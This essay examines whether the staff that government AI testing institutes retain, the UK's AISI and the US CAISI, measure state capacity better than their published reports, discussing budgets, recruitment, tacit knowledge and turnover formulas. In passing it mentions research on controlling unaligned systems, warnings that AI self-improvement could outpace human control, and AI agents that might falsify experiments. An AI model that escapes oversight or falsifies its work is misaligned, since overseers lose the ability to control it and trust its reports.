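# Retained technical expertise as a measure of state AI capacity

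## Government AI institutes and the people who work in them

Retained technical expertise is the current technical skill that a government can still use as staff come and go. In AI policy, the idea concerns the few public bodies that governments have founded since 2023 to test advanced AI. It raises the question of whether the staff those bodies keep are a better guide to state capacity than the reports they publish. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out the tasks it sets itself, including ones it has not foreseen.

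The most important institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a longer name in 2026. Both study the products of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They also need the kind of researchers those companies want to hire.

Their main work is pre-deployment testing, in which they examine a model before its developer releases it. A lab gives government evaluators access to the unreleased model. Often it provides a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency that houses CAISI. This helps because a finished product may refuse to assist with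 a cyberattack, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. The evaluators give the model tasks in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry, then report their findings to other parts of government and to the lab, which decides what to change.

Neither institute can block a release. Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) that no law requires anyone in the federal government or at the labs to listen to CAISI, and that AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. Labs give the institutes access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so they can also withhold it. The institutes can therefore influence releases only through their findings, and Transformer's evidence suggests that AISI's have more influence. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for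 its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos and Fable only days before the Commerce Department restricted them in 2026, with little effect on the decision.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation. On its careers page, the institute still justifies its existence by saying that responsible action on AI requires "technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". On that account, the government first needed the expertise, which would then make the institute's reports possible.

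Besides testing new models, the AI Security Institute lists work on misuse of AI for cyberattacks, the safeguards that labs build into their products, alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend) and control (how people can oversee a system that may not be aligned). It also studies whether models can carry out AI research or copy themselves without help, and how they influence people's views. It gives away much of its testing software, including a tool named Inspect, and has more than £15 million to award in research grants.

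Until the summer of 2026 AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT and divided its work among several other departments. Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, told the House of Lords that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* used both that name and the older "Cabinet Office" for AISI's new home. Consistent with the move, the Cabinet Office announced the institute's latest senior appointment in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

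The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to a minister's statement to Parliament and a later Cabinet Office announcement. These sources are more reliable than AISI's website, which had not been fully updated. In October 2026 the homepage still described AISI as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the careers page named DSIT as late as November.

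The move could also affect staff. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. In the Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko estimated that such a transition would take twelve months, or three generations of frontier models. These were predictions, and neither man gave a figure for staff who had already left.

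### The American centre and its three names

The Biden administration set up the American body inside NIST as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop described as a pivot away from "safety" in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explained in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The body is therefore now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it did most of the work described below as CAISI.

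CAISI has a broad mandate for its size. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes it as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing commercial systems. The centre is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess foreign adversaries' systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, help write voluntary standards and represent American interests abroad. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

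The centre's chain of command is less settled than its mandate. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, cited two former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned. The Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but also noted that the head of its parent institute, NIST, is its acting director. NIST still lists the centre as its own, so the centre formally remains part of NIST even if someone else directs its staff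 from day to day.

### Headcounts and budgets

Published figures for the two institutes often disagree, mostly because they count different things.

AISI claims more than 100 technical staff, and it lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Some sources give a figure of "roughly 100 employees", which cannot be a full current count if the technical staff alone exceed 100. It is probably either an older total or a count of only the technical staff. The technical figure is the useful one for assessing expertise, although it does not distinguish senior researchers from new graduates.

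NIST does not give a headcount on its page for CAISI, the American centre. Transformer put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, so CAISI would have fewer than 40 people if AISI employed 120, and fewer than 60 if AISI employed 180. In either case, the American government's main testing body for frontier AI has a few dozen people, and the departure of four or five would be a sizeable loss.

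The most reliable figure for British funding is AISI's own, £66 million per financial year. This excludes its priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, which the institute lists separately. Two other totals reported for AISI, £240 million and £360 million, are probably not annual spending. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. The difference between the two totals is exactly the £120 million that the government added in October 2026. Most likely, £240 million is a multi-year settlement and £360 million is that settlement plus the new money.

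HM Treasury promised "an additional £120 million" for AISI's testing and research in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not state a period, so the annual increase is unclear. The same announcement spread £23 million for a different institute over three years. The Budget then confirmed the £120 million, as Professional Security noted in *Budget comments* (2026). AISI's annual funding would rise from £66 million to £106 million if the new money were spread over three years, or to £90 million if it were spread over five.

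CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counted about $15 million for the year by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal modernisation fund, which CAISI is to spend over two years. Comparisons with Britain vary with the figure used. AISI's £66 million is roughly $88 million at about $1.34 to the pound. That is "almost six times the funding", as Transformer wrote, if CAISI has $15 million, and almost nine times if it has $10 million. The Associated Press, which counted only the $10 million, put CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's.

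Congress may narrow the gap. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. With $20 million, CAISI would still have less than a quarter of what AISI had before the October increase.

### How the institutes recruit

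AISI describes itself as a startup within government and recruits its senior staff largely from outside the ordinary civil service. In June 2026 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some have since left these posts. The technical staff come from industrial, academic and nonprofit labs, while the policy and operations teams include people from the prime minister's office, the national security agencies and private companies.

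Candidates for technical posts at AISI submit a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. They then have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas. Candidates for non-technical posts must meet the usual civil service rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in the UK.

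Security vetting complicates this openness. Not every role requires it, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level ten or more. AISI can therefore recruit a researcher from abroad who may have to wait two years before taking on work that needs clearance. If that person leaves after eighteen months, the institute will have used their skills but never on cleared work, and a replacement from abroad starts the wait again. Headcount does not show this, because it includes staff whether or not they can do cleared work.

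AISI advertises benefits to recruits that a company cannot easily match: access to several labs' models before release, freedom to pursue research without commercial pressure, opportunities to publish, and direct influence on government. It also pays technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salary, though the labs can still pay far more.

Some people work at AISI on secondment, meaning another employer has lent them for a limited period, and others work on consulting contracts. In the United States, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He also conceded that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI has still attracted some of them, including Paul Christiano, who was its head of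 AI safety in July and once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Because tours of duty are meant to end, a departure from an institute that hires on those terms may be what both sides planned, and whether it does damage depends on who is there to take over the work.

### Published tests and the ability to run the next one

An institute that has published a test may not be able to run the next one, on a model that does not yet exist. AISI, for instance, compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. That finding stays on the website even if the people who produced it leave, but measuring the lag again next year will take someone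 who can tell whether a model lacks a skill or the testers have set it up badly.

An institute's technical expertise and its published output can change independently. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, but its staff went on evaluating models internally, according to people quoted in the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Anyone who judged the centre by its public reports would have wrongly concluded that its capacity had collapsed. Publication did not stop entirely, since NIST has listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. A loss of expertise is harder to see from outside when output continues, because an institute can publish a backlog of finished studies for months after their authors have resigned.

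Headcounts also don't show turnover. AISI reports "100+ technical staff" on its website, but not how many people have joined or left. Two institutes could each begin and end a year with 100 technical staff, even if one replaced 5 people and the other replaced 40. At the second institute, 40 of the 100 would have worked there for less than a year, and 40 people who knew how last year's tests worked would have gone.

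## Why staff expertise might measure state capacity

In *Bureaucracy and Growth* (1999), the sociologist Peter Evans and the economist James Rauch tried to measure government capacity with a survey. They wanted to test a claim, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, that states work better when officials are appointed on merit and can expect a long, predictable career. Evans and Rauch asked specialists on 35 developing countries about the agencies that had run economic policy there between 1970 and 1990. Their questions included how officials got their jobs, how long they stayed, how their pay compared with that of private managers, and how often they moved between government and business. They scored each country on the answers and compared the scores with economic growth over the same two decades. Countries with higher scores had grown faster, even after Evans and Rauch allowed for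 each country's initial income and education level.

The study gives only indirect support for judging an AI institute by who stays. The specialists answered after the fact, and someone who knew that South Korea had boomed may have rated its ministries more favorably as a result. The score also combines merit recruitment, pay and career stability. When Rauch and Evans separated these in a follow-up study in 2000, they found the clearest benefit from merit recruitment and weaker evidence for the other two. Their survey also recorded how agencies treated their officials rather than what the officials could do.

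In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. He grouped the possible measures of an agency into procedures (such as whether it hires on merit), inputs (its money and the professional level of its staff), outputs, and autonomy (how much freedom politicians give it to do its job). Retained expertise is an input under this scheme, and AISI's published tests are outputs.

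Fukuyama rejected outputs as a measure because they depend on things outside an agency's control. Pupils' exam results, for example, reflect their families as well as their schools. Similarly, the number of vulnerabilities that AISI finds in a model depends partly on how many the developer left in it, so AISI's testers might find fewer in a given year because the labs' own security teams had improved. Fukuyama proposed judging agencies on capacity and autonomy together. He argued that the right amount of autonomy depends on capacity, since skilled officials do well with discretion and unskilled ones need tighter rules. So although he preferred inputs to results, he would not have measured staff alone. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a paper on how to design public bodies for AI, divides an institution's capacity into its people and its infrastructure, which for a body that tests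 AI would include computing power.

### The argument in four statements

British ministers already talk about AISI in terms of capacity. In the government release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of building "scientific capability inside government" to understand AI systems as they evolve. The case for measuring that capability by the people who stay runs as follows:

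1. Nobody can list in advance the tasks that advanced AI will create for governments.
2. The ability to do those tasks rests largely on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down.
3. People who have that knowledge are slow to replace.
4. Therefore the expertise that an institute retains predicts its later performance better than its past outputs do.

### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

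Before any of today's institutes existed, Stix wrote that it was difficult, if not impossible, to forecast what AI governance would require, because experts disagreed about how the technology would develop. She also noted that governments facing a surprise tend to use existing institutions because building new ones takes longer, and that new institutions are hard to change once established. If so, the staff an institute has when a surprise comes matter more than its founding plan.

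AISI's leaders gave a recent example of such a surprise. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), both directors of the institute, briefed Burnham on how AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that current safety techniques have serious limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. In the institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, staff warned that a speed-up of this kind could outpace the ability to measure what models can do.

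The letter also has a practical bearing on the first statement. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised it at length, reported that companies increasingly use their strongest models inside their own labs for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments could then learn of a model's abilities very late. AISI developed around pre-deployment testing, which would not happen for a model that never leaves the lab. The institute would need another way to get access to the model, and its staff would have to work out what to look for.

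Burnham's response created still more work for AISI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he promised AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, offered its expertise to labs for independent evaluation of their models, and opened it to other countries. Writing standards for a summit is very different work from attacking a model's safeguards, and the institute had only weeks to produce drafts.

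Even the tasks AISI foresaw have grown faster than it expected. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over two years, tasks would become 8 times as long at the old rate and almost 28 times as long if they doubled every five months. Tests designed for the old rate would then be far too easy.

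There are reasons to accept the first statement only in a weaker form. AISI already listed automated AI research among its subjects, so its staff had foreseen this kind of problem, though perhaps not its timing. De Zoete and Burnikell called their conclusion highly uncertain. Much of their data came from the labs' internal estimates, and shortages of computing power or training data could still slow progress. Their institute also has an obvious interest in persuading a prime minister that its work is growing.

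Unpredictable tasks make old skills less useful, as well as old reports. Someone who spent 2024 learning to break a chatbot's safeguards may be no better than a newcomer at judging whether a lab's AI agents are falsifying experiments. The argument for retained expertise therefore also has to assume that a tester's skill carries over to new problems better than a finished test does. That is plausible for general skills, such as designing an experiment or spotting a misleading result, but less so for knowledge of one generation of models.

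### What bomb designers could not write down

The best-known evidence on tacit knowledge in a state laboratory comes from nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers and other staff from the American weapons laboratories and studied the history of later bomb programmes. The designers had many documents and powerful computer models of a nuclear explosion. But the models were approximate, and designers needed judgement to know how far a new design could depart from tested ones before the models became unreliable. Younger designers learned that judgement by working beside older ones for years.

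MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long countries took to build a first bomb. The Soviet Union and Britain took longer than the United States, when they should have been much quicker if written information were enough. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took about four, even with a detailed description of the American bomb from its spies. Britain took more than five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, the world would in a limited sense have "uninvented" the bomb, because later designers would have to rediscover much of what their predecessors knew.

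The comparison of dates is suggestive, but each country also had to find uranium, build reactors and pay for it all, which takes time however good the designers are. One experiment also suggests the opposite. In the Nth Country Experiment, between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. The laboratory thought their design would work, though they never had to build it.

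This argument carries over only partly to testing AI. Anyone can run a hacking test with AISI's software, Inspect, but it takes experience to tell a model that cannot hack from a faulty test, much as bomb designers needed experience to judge their computer models. But an AI tester can change the set-up and rerun the test the same afternoon, whereas the United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. Faster feedback should shorten the apprenticeship. Knowledge of AI testing is also spread across companies, universities and nonprofits, so an institute that loses a skill can usually find someone outside who has it. AI agents may eventually take over part of the work too.

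There is a little direct evidence that governments have lacked this skill. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes an unnamed former federal official who said that when the government looked at new models in the past, the companies did "a lot of hand holding" and explained what they expected their systems to do. The official thought that agencies were now ready to take a model and test it themselves. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't separate tacit knowledge from the kind found in a manual. But in this account, the government had access to the model and lacked the expertise to interpret it without the developer.

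### How slowly an institute replaces people

Hiring delays do more harm in a field that moves quickly. Suppose a senior tester resigns, the institute takes four months to find a successor, and the successor takes six more to become fully useful (both figures are illustrative). If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it will quadruple over those ten months. At the older rate of one doubling every eight months, it would grow to about 2.4 times its starting value. The successor needs to know more than the person who left did, and a researcher from abroad may also have to wait for a security clearance.

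AISI's history is evidence that a state can build expertise quickly. The idea for it came out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Three years is fast for a government, but Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that she was kept up at night by how slowly institutions move compared with the technology.

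AISI acquired its expertise by hiring people who had trained elsewhere, many of them at the labs. So experts are slow to replace mainly when an institute must train its own. An institute can hire people with years of experience within a few months, as long as such people exist outside government and will accept the pay it offers. It still has to teach them what is specific to the institute, such as why colleagues chose one test over another.

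### From scarce skills to a prediction

Even if all of this is true, retained expertise may not predict performance better than past outputs do. Testing this would require recording both for several institutes each year, then checking which better predicted an independent rating of their work the following year. Nobody can do this properly yet because there are only two main institutes and about three years of history.

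The main argument for measuring expertise is that it shows a loss of capacity sooner. A current staff list shows a resignation at once, while a backlog of reports can hide it for months.

The case for measuring outputs is stronger than Fukuyama's objection suggests. When AISI finds a vulnerability and the lab fixes it, the testers must have known where to look, the lab must have given them the model in time, they must have had enough computing power, and somebody at the lab must have taken the result seriously. A list of staff is evidence only that the testers knew where to look. Fukuyama objected that outputs mix an agency's own merits with outside conditions. That mixture may be useful for forecasting next year's performance if outside conditions stay the same, but in 2026 they changed for both institutes.

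### AISI and the models it did not get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. De Zoete told Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's motive is less certain, but unnamed British officials cited by the Financial Times saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

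Three weeks later it apparently happened again, this time with two companies. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with foreign partners until American authorities had tested them. Its sources were unnamed, as was the senior official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had replied to ITPro before publication, and AISI's spokesperson said only that it continued to work closely with both. De Zoete's letter to Byrne confirms that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. That fits the official's remark only if American authorities tested the model first and then allowed AISI to test it. If Politico was right, AISI faced a delay that may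 have been long enough for it to miss the release.

AISI's staff knew as much about testing on 2 September as they had on 31 August, so any measure of retained expertise would have stayed the same. Yet AISI could not examine Mythos 5.1 before its release, and pre-release testing is the task it is best known for. Having more senior or longer-serving staff would not have made that examination possible.

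### CAISI after the June order

Public documents show that other agencies gained authority over testing in the United States. Republican senator Budd (2026) set out the main points in a letter to two White House officials. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to the Hindustan Times, a national security memo from the same period mentions security officials in its section on AI threats and omits CAISI.

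The reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing has weaker support. The claim comes from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, but he cited the same article, so his letter is not independent confirmation. A White House spokeswoman praised the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and did not address the instruction. There is better evidence that CAISI did stop publishing its research. By November the Associated Press was reporting this as fact, without attributing it to anyone, and reporting that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

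The evidence on CAISI's testing agreements is also partly public and partly from unnamed sources. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, noticed that the announcement of the agreements was no longer on the Commerce Department's website, which any reader could have checked. The Journal's unnamed sources claimed that White House officials had ordered its removal. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information, also based on an unnamed source, a Commerce Department official, that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly.

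CAISI is a less clear counterexample than AISI because it lost staff and directors in the same year. The remaining staff kept evaluating models but seem to have lost the freedom to tell outsiders what they found. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money. If the NSA tests models well, the American government as a whole may have lost little capability, even though CAISI has become less important.

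### Why the factors multiply

An institute needs expertise, access to models, computing power, the authority to get others to act on its findings, and enough independence to report them honestly. A shortage of one is hard to make up with more of another. For example, drafts of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and some companies wanted 14, according to Gold and Holmes. Twenty testers have 1,800 person-days over the full 90 days and 280 over 14. To do the same amount of work in 14 days, an institute would need about 129 testers, and they would get in one another's way.

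One can put this as a rough formula, with each factor scored from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the task needs):

capability = expertise × access × computing power × authority × independence

The scores below are invented.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Access | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Computing power | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Authority | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Independence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
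| Capability (product) | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Institute A has much better staff than the other institute but only a little over half its capability, so ranking the two by expertise would put them in the wrong order. Hiring more experts would also do little for Institute A. Raising its expertise from 0.9 to 1.0 adds about 0.02 to the product, whereas raising its access from 0.3 to 0.4 adds about 0.07.

Since no score can exceed 1, the product cannot exceed the score for expertise. Whatever their other scores, Institute B's capability lies between 0 and 0.6, and Institute A's between 0 and 0.9. Other strengths therefore cannot make up for a low expertise score, but a high one is compatible with almost any level of performance.

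The formula's scores make sense only for one task at a time, because the formula is too strict when applied to a whole institute. If a lab withholds a model, AISI's access for pre-deployment testing of that model is zero, and so is the product. But AISI's staff can still study open-weight models without anyone's permission, or test the withheld model once it is on sale.

Expertise, access and authority also affect one another. Labs have more reason to share a model with people who find real flaws in it. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role, and the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the unit capable of sophisticated testing, the Hindustan Times reported. Access also attracts staff, which is why AISI advertises it to recruits. When conditions are stable, the three will therefore tend to rise together, and a researcher who had data only on staff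 would find that expertise predicted performance fairly well. But some of that predictive power would come from access and authority, and the prediction would fail as soon as a lab or a White House official withdrew either one.

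## Measuring seniority, tenure and turnover

To test whether staffing predicts performance, a researcher would need four figures for each institute: how experienced its staff are (seniority), how long they have worked there (tenure), what share leave each year (the turnover rate), and what share of each year's recruits are still there later (cohort retention). The formulas are simple, but the results can mislead badly for institutes as small and young as AISI and CAISI.

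### Grades, years and experience at a lab

Seniority and tenure are easy to confuse. A researcher who joins AISI after ten years at a frontier lab is already senior on their first day, when their tenure is zero.

Grade is the easiest measure of seniority to collect, because personnel records already contain it. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers who could design controls on future AI agents, lists technical posts at Levels 3 to 7. From such levels one can calculate:

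senior share = technical staff at Level 5 or above ÷ all technical staff

An institute's senior share depends heavily on the level at which "senior" starts. Suppose an institute has 20 people at Level 3, 30 at Level 4, 25 at Level 5, 15 at Level 6 and 10 at Level 7. Its senior share is 50% if "senior" starts at Level 5 and 25% if it starts at Level 6. An average level is no better, since five people at Level 3 and five at Level 7 have the same average as ten at Level 5. A count of people at each level avoids both problems.

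AISI ties pay to "role scope and relevant experience", so a person's level is a fair guide to their responsibility but a poorer guide to what they know. The advertisement does not specify years of experience for any level or state which levels require work on frontier models. Level 5 could include both an academic with twelve years in machine learning who has never trained a large model and a 26-year-old who has spent most of their career training them. Secondees may have different terms, so a count by level could miss them.

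Official statistics may also hide changes in seniority at AISI. Its five levels have only four base salaries, because Levels 6 and 7 share one and differ only in their allowance. The four salaries probably match four ordinary civil service grades. If so, statistics that use those grades count Levels 6 and 7 together, and would not change if AISI replaced all its Level 7 staff with people at Level 6.

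Grades also drift upwards. In 2025, 75.0% of British civil servants worked at Executive Officer grade (the lowest management grade) or above, compared with 60.1% in 2015, according to the Cabinet Office. Some of that increase may reflect a real decline in clerical work. But Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026) named "continuing grade inflation", meaning higher grades for much the same work, as one reason median pay rose again this year. A rising share of senior staff is therefore weak evidence that an institute's staff have become more capable.

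Years of research experience are harder to inflate. One possible measure is the median number of years since each person's first full-time research job. This treats all years alike, but five years spent on image recognition before 2020 may help a tester less than one recent year with AI agents.

A third approach counts experience of building frontier models:

frontier share = technical staff who helped train or test a frontier model at a lab in the past three years ÷ all technical staff

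This measure comes closest to capturing the experience that a tester needs, but it depends on what "helped" means and leaves out people who became excellent testers inside the institute. The three-year limit is also arbitrary. An institute would do best to publish its frontier share beside its count of staff by grade, since a person can have plenty of responsibility and out-of-date knowledge, or the reverse.

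### Tenure and unfinished spells

Average tenure is the total time that current staff have worked at the institute, divided by the number of current staff. Cohort retention follows one group of recruits instead:

cohort retention = recruits still employed after a stated time ÷ all recruits in that group

Average tenure can be lower at an institute that has kept all its staff than at one that has lost half of them. Suppose Institutes A and B each open with 40 people. Institute A loses nobody and hires 60 more people after two years. On the day the new people arrive, its average tenure is (40 × 2 + 60 × 0) ÷ 100, or 0.8 years. Institute B loses 20 people after one year and hires nobody. Two years after it opens, its average tenure is (20 × 2) ÷ 20, or 2.0 years.

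| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff after two years | 100 | 20 |
| Average tenure | 0.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Two-year cohort retention | 100% | 50% |

Institute B has the higher average tenure although it has lost half its staff. Institute A has kept everyone, and its average is low only because it has grown. Like Institute A, AISI has grown since it was founded in 2023, so its average tenure would be low even if nobody had ever resigned.

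For people who still work at an institute, we know their tenure so far but not how long they will eventually stay. Looking only at people who have left creates a different problem, because at a three-year-old institute every completed stay lasted three years or less.

The usual solution is a survival curve, which estimates the share of recruits who remain after each length of service. The method, which statisticians call Kaplan-Meier, takes one period of service at a time. It divides the number who left during that period by the number who could have left during it, then multiplies together the shares who stayed:

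share remaining after t years = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here n₁ is the number of people the institute could observe through their first year of service, and d₁ is how many of them left in that year. The other terms are the same counts for later years.

A hypothetical institute hires 50 people when it opens and 50 more two years later. By the end of the institute's third year, the original group has lost 5 people in their first year of service, 9 in their second and 9 in their third. The later group, hired only a year earlier, has lost 10.

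| Year of service | Could have left | Left | Stayed that year | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 15 | 85% | 85% |
| Second | 45 | 9 | 80% | 68% |
| Third | 36 | 9 | 75% | 51% |

The 40 remaining people from the later intake count in the first row and then drop out of the calculation, since it isn't yet known whether they will stay through their second year. By this estimate, about 51% of recruits stay at least three years. Simpler methods give quite different impressions. Of the 100 people hired, 67 still work there, but this share is higher only because many of them have had little time to leave. The 33 who left stayed about 1.3 years on average, assuming they typically left midway through a year, which makes it seem that hardly anyone stays long.

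The method assumes that later recruits will behave in their second and third years as the earlier ones did. That could easily be wrong for AISI, where people hired before the move to the Cabinet Office may have wanted a different job from people hired after it. The estimates are also less reliable towards the right-hand end of the curve, where they are based on fewer people.

These formulas require a definition of tenure. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Data Definitions* defined length of service as all federal civilian employment plus creditable military service. An analyst who spent eight years in the Army and joined CAISI last month would have just over eight years of service but one month of tenure at CAISI, which is the figure needed here. Time in post is a third measure. The Institute for Government's *Moving on* found that managers across Whitehall stayed in post for less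 than two years, but a manager who changes post has not necessarily left the organisation. An institute could keep all its people and still lose a team's working knowledge if it moved them between teams every few months.

Reorganisation also complicates measuring tenure in Britain. Statisticians check that each official's civil service start date is no later than the date they joined their department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026), so departments already supply both dates. Neither is necessarily the date someone joined AISI. If AISI's staff received new department dates when they moved to the Cabinet Office, calculating tenure from those dates would make it look as if they had all started on the same day.

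### Who counts as a leaver

The turnover rate has a standard formula, which the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) uses for the British civil service:

turnover rate = people who left during the year ÷ average of headcount at the start and end of the year

Turnover can be calculated from recent civil service figures. The Cabinet Office counted 549,660 civil servants in March 2025. *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (Markson, 2026) gives a headcount of 558,000 for March 2026; the figure in its title is for full-time equivalents. Civil Service World reported that 37,945 people left during the year, which is 6.9% of the average headcount of 553,830.

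A raw number of leavers is not enough to measure turnover. DSIT once told MPs that 148 employees had left since its records began, in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces. Without a headcount and a period, readers cannot tell from that answer alone whether 148 is a lot.

Dividing by average headcount can make the turnover rate misleading when an institute changes size quickly. In the year Institute B lost 20 of its 40 people, its average headcount was 30, so its turnover rate was 67% although only half its staff had left. Growth can distort the rate in the other direction. If an institute grows from 60 people to 140 while 15 leave, its turnover rate is 15%. But if all 15 belonged to the original 60, the institute has lost a quarter of the people who knew its early work.

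The definition of leaving matters more. The 6.9% covers only people who left the civil service altogether. Another 11,855 moved between departments, which the Institute for Government reports separately as internal turnover. Counting them raises the rate to about 9.0%. Neither figure includes moves within a department, because the government does not publish them. So if a tester had left AISI for another team in DSIT while AISI was still part of the department, the move would not have appeared in the official turnover figures.

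American definitions distinguish a transfer to another agency from a resignation, a retirement or the end of a fixed appointment. The last category would identify people who left because their terms had ended. Many specialists hold "excepted" posts, which agencies fill outside the ordinary competitive rules. But in OPM's older database, someone who left such a post for another agency counted as a new hire there, even though the agency they left could record a transfer. Anyone studying only the receiving agency's data would have mistaken an experienced official for a newcomer to government.

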